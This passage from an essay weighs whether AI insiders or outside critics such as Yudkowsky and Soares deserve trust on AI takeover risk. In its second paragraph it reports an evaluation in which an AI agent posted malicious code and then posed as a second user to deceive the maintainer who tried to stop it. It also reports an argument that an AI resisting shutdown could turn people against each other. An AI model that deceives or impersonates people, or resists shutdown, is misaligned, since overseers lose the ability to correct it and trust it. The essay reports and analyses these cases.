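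His recommendation, however, would be costly for OpenAI. He said companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft of the results. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he expected the repairs to take months, possibly 6 to 12, and admitted that few people shared his view. A board member who wanted to advertise OpenAI's products or protect its lead would be very unlikely to give this advice.

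Listeners could also judge some of his reasons for themselves. Field describes an example from his lecture, in which an AI agent posted malicious code during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainer tried to stop it, the agent posed as a second user to argue that the code was acceptable. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI resisting a shutdown could set people with conflicting goals against each other, until the public no longer knew whether to blame the AI, the company or the government. The evaluation shows that an existing system deceived someone to complete a task, but it doesn't establish the 10%, which remains Christiano's personal estimate.

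### The outsider argument today

The outsider argument's main assumption, which Sofge made in 2015, is that the people who build AI know best whether it is dangerous. Some people now use that assumption to support the warnings. The Next Web thought the July letter was different because its signatories were "Not outside critics, but the engineers and executives closest to the frontier". VandeHei and Allen ended their account of the companies' pleas for regulation with "Maybe we should believe them."

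Deferring to insiders is reasonable on matters that only they can see, such as how much of a company's research AI already does. But their views are no better a guide to how a superintelligence would behave than they were in 2015.

The original argument still plausibly applies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither is known for building AI systems. Ten years before the book came out, Steve Johnson made the same complaint in his reply to Alexander, writing that he trusted researchers with working programs "infinitely more" than an institute that produced only speculation. The charge of profiting from AI fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly because they want to stop companies from building superintelligence, though they do have a book to sell and an institute that relies on donors.

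The argument is better founded against Yudkowsky and Soares than it was against Bostrom. Bostrom claimed only that catastrophe was plausible, and most practitioners in Grace's surveys gave it some chance. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain, and few practitioners agree with them. In his criticism of the July letter, which thezvi reproduces, Soares wrote that experts disagreed over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2% to 20% or above 90%. Their book is also about machines built with methods like today's, whereas Bostrom mostly reasoned about any superintelligence, however people made it. Those who train current systems have relevant evidence about what such methods produce, and not knowing some of it could lead Yudkowsky and Soares astray, though a critic would still have to point to the mistake.

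Deferring to practitioners would not make a reader of the book feel safe. Christiano has far more experience of training AI than either author, and he doesn't share their near-certainty. But according to Patel, he thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.
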